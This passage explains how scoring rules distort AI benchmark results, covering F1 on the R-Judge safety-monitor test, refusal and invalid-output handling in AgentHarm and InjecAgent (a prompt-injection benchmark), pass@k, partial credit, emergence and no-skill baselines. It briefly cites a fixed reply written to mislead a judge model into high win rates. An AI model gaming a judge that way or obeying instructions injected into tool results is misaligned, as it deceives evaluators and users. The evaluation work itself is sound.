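A benchmark can avoid some of this by publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalty. The accuracy of those shares depends on the program that sorts the replies. Under plain accuracy, mistaking an abstention for a wrong answer doesn't change the score, because both score zero, but with a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, each such mistake lowers the score by 4 points. Do Rosario and colleagues found before their main test that their program for recognising abstentions was failing silently, and that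 its backup would have marked every abstention as a wrong answer.

Hedged replies are harder to classify. "I would guess 1987, but check" gives the user both an answer and a warning, and Kalai and colleagues note that a scheme with only three outcomes has no category for it. A grader that treats the reply as an ordinary answer gives no credit for the warning, but if it treats the reply as an abstention, a model could avoid all penalties by attaching the same warning to every guess.

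## Combining marks into a headline score

After marking every item, an evaluator has to combine the marks into one number. The choice of method can change how models rank even when the marks stay the same, because each method favours some patterns of success and failure over others.

### F1 and the constant answer

If a model answers "positive" for every item, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate π, the share of items that are positive. Therefore

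F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

A model that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate of positives. This is the formula given earlier for marking all of a text as wrong, and it gives 0.67 at a base rate of 50% and 0.95 at 90%. If the model instead answers "positive" at random with probability q, its precision is still about π but its recall is only about q, so its F1 is about 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q. A model that ignores the items therefore does best under F1 by always answering "positive".

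Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, with "unsafe" as the positive class. Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with enough valid verdicts scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

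The table compares F1 with specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, and balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity. The F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and DeepSeek-V3 are estimates based on their specificity and balanced accuracy.

| Policy or model | F1 | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
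| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

F1 rewards always answering "unsafe" and specificity rewards always answering "safe", but balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, rewards neither. A model that ignores the input and answers "unsafe" with probability q has an expected recall of q and an expected specificity of 1 − q, so its expected balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any q.

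Llama 3.1 8B is level with o3-mini on F1, although it labels 96% of the safe records unsafe and is barely more informative than labelling every record unsafe. Mistral Nemo can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent, yet it scores lower than that constant answer would. Wang and colleagues describe all five low scorers as able to discriminate. Claude 3 Haiku must be one of the five, but its balanced accuracy of 0.51 is within sampling error of chance, so the description seems generous in its case.

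The result also depends on which class the benchmark treats as positive. If R-Judge computed F1 for "safe" instead, always answering "safe" would score 0.64 and always answering "unsafe" would score zero.

Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives the two error rates equal weight however common each class is in practice. If one record in 1,000 were unsafe, a monitor with o3-mini's specificity of 0.97 would raise about 30 false alarms for every unsafe record it read. A company planning to use such a monitor needs both error rates and its own estimate of how common unsafe records are.

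The choice of metric can also change a research finding. Wang and colleagues checked whether R-Judge scores follow general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 when R-Judge was scored by F1 and 0.71 by balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 by specificity.

### Refusals, failures and invalid outputs

AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, tests whether agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. A grader records the share of each task's criteria that the agent met, and Wang and colleagues subtract the average from 1 to get a safety score. AgentHarm also records whether the agent refused, but this does not affect the score. An agent that refuses at once scores 1, and so does an agent that tries to help but cannot get its first tool to work.

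The rule is reasonable for measuring how much harm an agent would do today. As a measure of whether an agent is willing to do harm, it is biased towards incompetent agents. A developer could lower an agent's score by improving its use of tools, without making it any more willing to help with crimes.

Inability probably does not explain most of the differences between models. The AgentHarm score correlated with a separate count of refusals across 19 models (0.69). It also correlated with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, after adjustment for general knowledge (0.72). But the score alone does not show why an individual model got it. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, of the 18 models that completed all three of the audit's main benchmarks, and was one of the least knowledgeable. It may have refused or failed more often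 than the others.

InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the results its tools return. Its score is the share of attacks that fail, counting only valid outputs. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and tended to be higher for more capable models. Wang and colleagues also calculated the score in two other ways, first counting every invalid output as a successful attack and then counting every one as safe.

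| Model | Valid outputs, of 300 | Valid outputs only | Invalid counts as attacked | Invalid counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 248 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4.1 nano leads o3-mini in the official score but trails it by almost 10 points if invalid outputs count as successful attacks. Llama 3.1 8B is 39 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash in the official score but slightly ahead if invalid outputs count as safe. An agent that cannot produce a valid action may well be harmless, but that does not show it can resist an attack.

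AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge rank the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B comes first on AgentHarm, second from last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge specificity. With only seven models, Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

### Several attempts at each task

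When an evaluator runs each task several times, the average score doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 0.5, but they differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

| Model | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
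|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94 | 0.5⁴ = 0.06 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Programmers were already using pass@k for code when Sierra proposed pass^k in the original τ-bench paper. If a program can check each attempt, as a proof checker can, a user can run model A four times and keep one that works. A customer who asks an airline's agent to change a flight usually gets one attempt, and a wrong change may be hard to undo, so consistency matters more for that task.

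Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found real models that resemble A and B. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. The table's last column comes from their count of the tasks each model solved every time.

| Model | Average | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
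| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have average scores about one point apart. But by pass@20, which counts a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, Kimi-K3 ranks first of the 18 models and GPT-6 Astra ranks eleventh. The number of tasks solved on every attempt is more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra as for Kimi-K3.

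The way an evaluator estimates these measures also matters. If a model solves a task c times in n attempts, Sierra's unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves a task 6 times in 8 gets 15/70, or 0.21, for pass^4. Li and colleagues instead report (c/n)^k for pass^20, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever c is below k and so hardly separates models on difficult tasks.

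Their estimate overstates the scores of inconsistent models. With four attempts per task, it would give model A an average pass^4 of 0.17 instead of 0.06, while model B would still get 0.50. In their results, it raises Kimi-K3 from 13.4% to 17.6% and GPT-6 Astra only from 45.6% to 46.9%. The 47.5% they report for Claude Opus 5 equals its share of tasks solved every time, so they may have calculated it differently.

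Comparing pass^k with the average shows whether a model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. In Sierra's original tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on average, and about 25% in all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved only about 2% (0.61⁸) all eight times. Its performance was therefore closer to model B's than the fall from 61% to 25% might suggest.

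A model that is only guessing can raise its pass@k by varying its guesses between attempts, or its pass^k by repeating the same guess. On four-option questions, picking an option at random on each attempt gives a pass@4 of 68% and a pass^4 of 0.4%. Always picking C gives about 25% on both, if the correct answers are evenly spread across the options.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes measuring consistency separately from success. If p is a model's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the evaluator averages this over tasks. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0, while one that gets the same result on every attempt at a given task scores 1. A model that always fails therefore also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

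Readers often can't calculate any of this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run, which is not enough to tell A from B.

### Tasks with several parts

A single task with several parts raises the same issue. Proportional credit scores a model by the share of parts it gets right, while all-or-nothing credit gives it a point only if every part is right. Other schemes fall in between. In some questions on Vietnam's national school-leaving exam, candidates judge four statements true or false, and since 2025 each additional correct judgment has been worth more than the one before.

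| Correct judgments | Proportional | Vietnamese exam | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average from coin flips | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, gave eight models 21 of these exams and marked them by the official rule. They note that flipping coins earns more on average on these questions (0.31) than guessing does on a four-option question (0.25). But the official rule still rewards guessing much less than proportional credit would, since proportional credit would give the coin flipper 0.50.

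The rule gives more points for the same number of correct judgments when they are concentrated in fewer questions. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions and scored 1.75 points. A fixed pattern of answers, which Nguyen and colleagues chose without reading the questions, got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and scored 2.35. Both had 11 correct judgments out of 16, so proportional credit would have given each 2.75. All-or-nothing credit would have given the model 0 and the fixed pattern 2.

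This was an unusual case, and Qwen3.5-27B did much better overall. It judged 92.6% of the statements correctly and earned 0.884 points per question under the official rule, compared with 0.926 under proportional credit. On the 2025 history exam, using the official rule instead of proportional credit lowered the model from the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates to the 77th.

The official rule also reverses the order of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5%) but earned slightly less per question (0.881). The gap is too small to show that either model is better, but the reversal shows that the share of correct statements does not determine the mark.

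All-or-nothing credit is much harsher when a task has many parts. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas et al., 2026) tests agents on long healthcare and finance tasks, with a median of 47.5 criteria per healthcare task. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest healthcare pass rate, at 24.7%. That rises to 37.8% if an attempt may miss one criterion, and to 62.4% if it needs to meet only 90% of them.

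With so many criteria, small errors by the judge model add up. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a flawless answer to a 50-criterion task would pass only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). An agent's pass rate therefore depends partly on how long the rubric is and how strict the judge is.

The strict rule still has a good justification. Finley and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must decide whether an investment fund's reports can go to a client. An agent could find the $25.7 million pricing error, set the wrong condition for releasing the reports, and still meet 95% of the criteria. Proportional credit would give that answer nearly full marks, even though following it could lead the firm to send a report with a serious error.

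*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, makes some criteria mandatory, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise it scores 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria it meets. Minor omissions therefore lower the score, but never below 0.40. The benchmark's designers have to judge correctly which criteria are serious enough to be mandatory, because moving a single criterion into that group can reduce a high score to zero.

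### Pass marks

Many benchmarks calculate a proportional score and then apply a pass mark. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. The table shows how the choice of pass mark affects the results of three OpenAI models running in the same agent software.

| Model | Pass mark 75% | Pass mark 85% | Pass mark 90% |
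|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.3% | 42.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.3% | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.3% | 29.9% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna pass the same number of tasks when the pass threshold is 75%, but GPT-5.6 Sol passes twice as many when it is 90%. A different agent built on GPT-6 Sol ranks seventeenth of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate. One possible reason is that an output in the wrong format scores zero on every component. That lowers the average much more than a near miss would, but both count as one failed task in the pass rate.

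These are exceptions. Across the 19 agents, rankings by average score and by pass rate have a correlation of 0.90, and any pass mark from 75% to 90% gives a ranking close to the official one. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a version of pass^3 with a pass mark. Small changes to its pass mark of 0.75 barely affected the ranking, but raising it to 0.90 lowered agreement with the original ranking to 0.74 (Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the same order).

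Pass marks lose information when most models score well above or well below them. In *DAYJOB*, ten of the 30 configurations never passed a healthcare task, so the strict score cannot rank those ten against each other. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) finds that the best agents tie because they all reach the pass mark. Adjusting the pass mark for each task did not separate them, but using several pass marks or a continuous score did.

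Continuous scores need their own limits. The paper discusses a score that is 0 for the original program and 1 for matching an expert's speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. On one task, the expert made the program only 0.1% faster. An agent that made it 10% faster would score about 95, and that score could outweigh failures on dozens of other tasks. The paper therefore caps each task's score at 3.

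### Sudden abilities

All-or-nothing credit can also make steady progress look abrupt. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and appeared once models passed a certain size. Multi-step reasoning was one example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that performance on such a task stays at the level of random guessing until that size and then rises well above it. If abilities really appear this way, tests on small models are little help in predicting what larger ones will do.

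In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. In a passage that *Emergence* (2025) quotes, they said the same outputs showed a jump under a nonlinear or discontinuous metric and smooth, predictable change under a linear or continuous one.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Suppose an answer has k parts, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each part right independently with probability s. Its expected proportional credit is s, but its chance of getting everything right is s^k. With ten parts:

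| Chance that each part is right | Proportional credit | All-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

As accuracy on each part rises from 50% to 80%, the model still fails almost every item. A smaller rise, from 80% to 99%, increases the share of items it gets right from 11% to 90%. If the error rate on each part falls in proportion to model size raised to the power −α, a model must be roughly k^(1/α) times larger to reach the same high accuracy on a k-part item as on a one-part item. With ten parts and α = 0.5, it must be 100 times larger.

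A pass mark can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises gradually with model size, while the benchmark reports only how often that score exceeds a threshold. The reported success rate can then rise steeply around one model size.

This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. That paper reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence that a model's behaviour can change suddenly even when the measure has no pass mark. It is weaker evidence about the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, because word length and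 vocabulary describe the style of a model's output more than its ability to do a task.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump in score is real or an illusion depends on what the metric means for the task. An accountant has little use for a ten-digit total with one wrong digit, so a jump in exact match can be a real jump in usefulness even if the model's accuracy on each digit rose smoothly. Accuracy on each digit is more informative for predicting the next model's abilities, because it starts to rise long before the totals come out right.

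## Testing a scoring rule with answers that show no skill

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge gets a higher F1 score than five real models do. Zhu et al. and Wang et al. found this by scoring no-skill policies, which are ways of answering that ignore the content of the task. Anyone who builds or uses a benchmark can run the same test, usually with very little computation, because most of these policies don't need a model.

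Few leaderboards show these scores. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for human survey respondents, recommends adding three to five statistical baselines to a benchmark. A leaderboard that compares language models only with one another can hide that they all do worse than a method that uses no language model.

### The procedure

1. List the no-skill policies that suit the task.
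2. Run each through the official scorer, with the same number of attempts and the same treatment of invalid outputs as the models get.
3. Choose the best policy on a random half of the items and record its score on the other half. Repeat this with many random splits and average the results to get the baseline.
4. Subtract the baseline from each model's score, and report the difference with an interval.

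| Task | No-skill policies to try |
|---|---|
| Short answers | an empty reply, the most common reference answer |
| Multiple choice | always the same letter, a random letter |
| Yes-or-no labels | always yes, always no, a coin flip |
| Marking lines or time intervals | everything, every tenth line, a random window |
| Finding one step in a sequence | always the first, middle or last step, a random step |
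| Agent tasks | stopping at once, random valid actions, an empty file |
| Open-ended answers graded by a judge | the same reply to every prompt |

For judge-graded benchmarks, the fixed reply should include text written to mislead the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), one such reply, unrelated to any of the prompts, had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The third step scores the best policy on different items, which removes the part of its advantage that came from luck on the original items. That part is small when the policy is chosen from a few fixed ones and large when it is chosen from many random ones.

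The result of the fourth step is the gain, score − baseline. The skill score divides the gain by the most that any model could have gained:

skill score = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

If the no-skill policy scores 0.70 and the model scores 0.79, the model has gained 0.09 of the 0.30 between that baseline and a perfect score, so its skill score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline.

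The interval should account for the model and the no-skill policy having answered the same items. Suppose that, out of 200 items, only the model is right on 38, only the policy is right on 20, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The gain is 18/200 = 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.038, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.16. Treating the baseline as fixed gives an interval for the skill score of about 0.05 to 0.55.

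McNemar's test uses only the 58 items on which the two differ, and gives a p-value of about 0.03. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to find flawed multiple-choice questions, applies this test to its judges. It marks a judge's accuracy as significant only if the judge beats all three trivial baselines, which are always answering "flawed", never answering "flawed" and flipping a coin. It also corrects for multiple comparisons. The usual correction for three comparisons lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.017, and the model in the example would no longer pass.

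Subtracting the same baseline from every model's score doesn't change how the models rank on that benchmark. Averaging skill scores over several tasks can change the ranking, because a one-point gain raises the skill score more when the baseline is higher. Suppose the baselines on two tasks are 0.90 and 0.50. Model A scores 0.95 and 0.50, and model B scores 0.90 and 0.60. B has the higher average score (0.75 against 0.725), but A has the higher average skill score (0.25 against 0.10).

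The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If human annotators agree with one another only 65% of the time, an evaluator can replace the 1 in the denominator with 0.65. *Plausible but Not Valid* recommends measuring this human ceiling as well as the baselines, because gaps on a leaderboard are hard to interpret without them.

### Random key presses in a psychology benchmark

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes this test. In the benchmark, AI agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, as human volunteers do online. The score, out of 100, is weighted 15% for finishing the experiment, 35% for accuracy, and 50% for showing patterns of behaviour that are usual in people. The researchers wrote a program that presses a random valid key on every trial. They ran it ten times per experiment and scored it with the same code they used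 for four inexpensive models.

| Model or policy | Average score | Gain | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 27.3 | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 12.9 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0.07 |
| Random keys | 31.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.4 | −4.9 | −0.07 |

Gemini's score is 1.6 times GPT-5.4 nano's, but its gain is almost six times as large. Qwen scored lower than the random program, mainly because it abandoned many experiments partway through. It averaged 48.3 in the 41 of its 100 sessions that produced enough data to test for human patterns.

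The random program gets about 17 of its 31 points for always finishing. Most of the rest comes from the tests for human patterns. A pattern gets full marks if it is statistically significant and half marks if it only points in the expected direction, which random behaviour often does. The program fully passed 15 of 384 such tests, about 4%, but its average mark on this part was 0.184, so most of that mark must come from half credit.

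An earlier run of the random program had exposed worse problems. Its key presses passed four tests too easily, so Fernandez and colleagues tightened two, dropped one and replaced the fourth.

All four models scored below the random program on one experiment, in which the player harvests a patch that yields less and less and must decide when to move on. The models stayed at the patch on 96% of decisions, so they chose the best action less often than the random program did. The scoring rule is not obviously the cause, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, scored 77.7 in its only session, compared with 32.6 for random key presses.

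### Always naming the last step

Several benchmarks give a model the record of an agent's failed run and test whether it can find the step that went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested how well a program could do this without reading the record.

They collected failed τ-bench runs by Llama 3.1 agents of two sizes and labelled the decisive step in each. To find it, they replayed the run and looked for the first database change that made the task impossible to complete. Many agents had stopped without making such a change. For those runs, they labelled the step where the agent gave up, which was either handing the customer to a human or its last tool call.

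The table compares two no-skill policies with the researchers' method, which picks the step where the agent's internal activity looks least like that of successful runs.

| Failed runs | Random step | Always the last step | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 70-billion-parameter agent (39) | 14% | 67% | 31% |
| Airline, 8-billion-parameter agent (34) | 50% | 88% | 53% |
| Retail, 8-billion-parameter agent (110) | 31% | 96% | 12% |

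The 53% result on the second row is only three points above the 50% that a random choice gets. Many of these runs were very short. On the retail runs, the researchers' method scored 12%, but 13 of the 110 runs had only one step. Every method gets those right, and they account for the whole 12%, so the researchers' method seems to have found almost nothing.

Model judges also scored lower than the last-step policy, partly because their prompts didn't explain how the labels worked. With an ordinary prompt, Mistral Small 24B found the labelled step in 41% of the smaller agent's airline runs. When the prompt explained that, for an agent that stopped, the label marked the point where it gave up, accuracy rose to 85%, still just below the 88% for always naming the last step. For the larger agent, accuracy rose from 5% to 31%.

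The last-step policy does well because of the labels. Replay of a larger set of 596 failures found that only 66 (11%) contained a step that made the task impossible. On 38 failures that did have such a step, Naagarajan and Streif found that the best fixed position was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random step. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the 44% extends from 29% to 60%, so the fixed position could still have a modest advantage, but far smaller than the one in the table.

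### Which methods kept an advantage

Their correction follows the procedure above. They choose the best of three policies (first, middle or last step) on a random half of the runs, then score it on the other half to get the baseline. They report each method's gain with a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the runs, and a permutation test of whether the gain could be chance. When they test many methods together, they also adjust for the number of tests.

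Choosing the policy on separate runs made little difference because there were only three policies to choose from. Choosing it on the same runs would have raised the baseline by 0.011 on average and by 0.046 at most.

Of 30 combinations of method and dataset, six showed a reliable gain. All six used judge models to find the first wrong step in written solutions from ProcessBench, a maths benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B found that step in 52% of the solutions to school-level problems, compared with 19% for always choosing the best fixed position. The first wrong steps are spread through the solutions, so position alone is of little help in finding them.

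The researchers also applied the correction to published results on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The baseline for its 126 algorithm-generated runs is 15.9%, from always choosing the first step. For its 58 hand-crafted runs, it is 12.1%, from always choosing the last step. Each cell gives a method's accuracy, then its gain in percentage points with a 95% interval.

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
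|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, +36 (25 to 46) | 27.6%, +16 (2 to 29) |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9%, +27 (16 to 37) | 20.7%, +9 (−5 to 21) |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, +22 (12 to 33) | 17.2%, +5 (−7 to 17) |
| CHIEF | – | 29.3%, +17 (2 to 31) |
| Best method in the original paper | 25.4%, +10 (−1 to 19) | 8.6%, −3 (−14 to 7) |

RAFFLES kept a clear advantage over the baseline on both sets. AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT kept one on the algorithm-generated runs, and CHIEF kept one on the hand-crafted runs. AgenTracer's 42.9% is for a version that is also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it scored 37.3% and still reliably beat the baseline.

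These conclusions depend on which policies are tested. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, much better than always naming the first, middle or last. The original paper's best method scores 25.4%, slightly below this policy, which requires no reading. The three newer methods still score well above it.

The same issue affects a second result in the paper, on detecting that a run has failed. The paper uses ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gets 0.5. The internal-activity method scored 0.787, which is 0.15 above the 0.640 that the researchers got using transcript length. But counting the steps scored 0.716, which reduces the gain over the best simple baseline to 0.07. The gain is only 0.01 on airline runs (0.783 against 0.769), but 0.21 on retail runs.

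The skill score also stops being useful when the baseline is very close to 1, as it is on the retail runs, where the internal-activity method's skill score is −23.3. Naagarajan and Streif suggest treating 1 − baseline as at least 0.10, which changes the score to −8.5, but the plain gain of −0.85 is easier to understand.

### The best of several random attempts

Most of these tests give the no-skill policy only one attempt, whereas a developer may train a detector with ten random seeds and publish the best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?*, by Zongye Lyu, measures how much this difference matters for the metrics that replaced point adjustment in anomaly detection.

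The main data are 250 time series, each with one anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the points. For each series, Lyu generated 41 sets of anomaly scores without using the data. Ten were independent random numbers, ten were random walks (lines that drift up and down in small random steps), ten had one spike in a random place, ten had regular spikes, and one was constant. Lyu compared these with six real detectors.

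A no-skill attempt succeeds on a series if it reaches 90% of the best real detector's score. Lyu calls a metric "gameable" if this happens on at least a quarter of the series. The table gives the share of series on which the best of N attempts succeeds, for some of the 12 metrics tested.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Attempts needed to become gameable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
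| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| Range-based ROC-AUC | 5% | 27% | 64% | 9 |
| ROC-AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | more than 41 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | more than 41 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | more than 41 |

Point-adjusted F1 could be gamed from about the first attempt, but none of the replacements could be gamed in just one. With 41 attempts, affiliation F1 did worse than point-adjusted F1, which random scores matched on about 76% of series.

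Affiliation F1 fails first because a random detector scores about 0.68 on it. The best real detector typically scores 1.00, so a random attempt can reach 0.90 with only moderate luck. Even a detector that was off by four times the anomaly's length got at least 98% of the best score.

Random scores get a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 on average, but individual results can vary widely. If the scores are independent random numbers, luck averages out over a 100-point anomaly, and the result is rarely more than 0.06 from 0.5. A random walk barely moves during a short anomaly, so all 100 points get similar scores. Its ROC-AUC is then roughly the share of normal points that score lower than the anomaly, which could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

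If every value is about equally likely, a random walk has a 10% chance of reaching 0.9, and at least one of ten walks reaches it 65% of the time. This is close to the table's 60% for the full set of attempts, which includes ten walks. By the same estimate, someone who tried only random walks would pass the 25% mark in about three attempts (1 − 0.9³ = 27%), so the figure of 9 to 11 attempts probably depends on Lyu's mix of policies.

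Luck is less likely to produce a high score on precision-recall metrics because they count false alarms against the few true anomalies. Suppose anomalies make up 0.34% of all points, and a lucky random walk ranks them all in the top 10%. Its ROC-AUC is at least 0.9, but its precision in that top tenth is only 3.4%. In Lyu's results, the best of 41 no-skill attempts typically scored 0.03 on VUS-PR, compared with 0.47 for the best real detector.

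This protection weakens when anomalies are common. On NAB, a benchmark where anomalies typically cover 10% of the points, VUS-PR and range-based F1 both became gameable with 41 attempts, the best of which succeeded on 25% and 35% of series respectively. The results also depend on how strong the real detectors are. On SMD, a set of server measurements, the best of 41 attempts succeeded on only 7% of series even under affiliation F1, which Lyu attributes to better detectors. A metric that passes against one set of detectors can also fail against another, as PA%K did in Gim and Min's tests on the Mars rover data.

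One precision-recall metric, range-AUC-PR, did count as gameable, on 52% of series. Lyu excludes it from the verdict because the real detectors scored poorly on those series, which made the detectors easy to match. But the result still matters to an evaluator, because a constant score typically got 0.51, as much as the best real detector, while random numbers got 0.01. The cause may be how the software calculates the area, since the area under a straight line from perfect precision at zero recall to almost zero precision at full recall is about 0.5.

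### Matching the baseline to the number of attempts

The remedy is to give the no-skill policy as many attempts as the model had. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, worked this out for accuracy. Let F(k) be the chance that one random guesser gets at most k of n questions right. The chance that t independent guessers all get at most k is F(k)^t, so the expected accuracy of the best one is

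(1/n) Σ k[F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n.

On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, one random guesser is expected to score 50%, and the best of ten is expected to score 57.5%. This gap is smaller on a longer test. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the expected best score to reach 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno applied this to six language models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of solved examples to put in the prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those (22%), it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts tried.

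An evaluator can avoid the calculation by choosing the prompt or random seed on one set of items and reporting its score on another, because the ordinary baseline then applies again. If the evaluator doesn't do this, Lyu recommends publishing the number of attempts behind the score so that readers can calculate what score to expect from luck alone.

### Rule, labels or items

A high no-skill score shows that something is wrong with a benchmark, but not which part. Always naming the last step scored well under an ordinary matching rule, which gives credit if the predicted step equals the labelled one. Changing that rule would not help, but better labels removed most of the strategy's advantage. On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent's score depends on both the choice of tasks and the scoring rule.

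To find out why no-skill answers score well, an evaluator can keep them fixed and change one part of the benchmark at a time. Zhang and colleagues did this when they rescored ComtradeBench's invented records against the real data, and found that the scoring rule was at fault. A reverse test supported this finding. Attaching a false report to correct data lowered the score by 0.398, while attaching a tidy report to invented data did not lower it.

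That benchmark also had a problem that a better scorer could not fix. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5. The script did real work, so it was not a test of answers with no skill, but its score shows how little the models added. The software around each model retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the scorer, the models still tied. When they also left those decisions to the models, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

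### Biases that a no-skill test misses

A model that scores below a no-skill baseline may still have some skill, as Mistral Nemo did on R-Judge.

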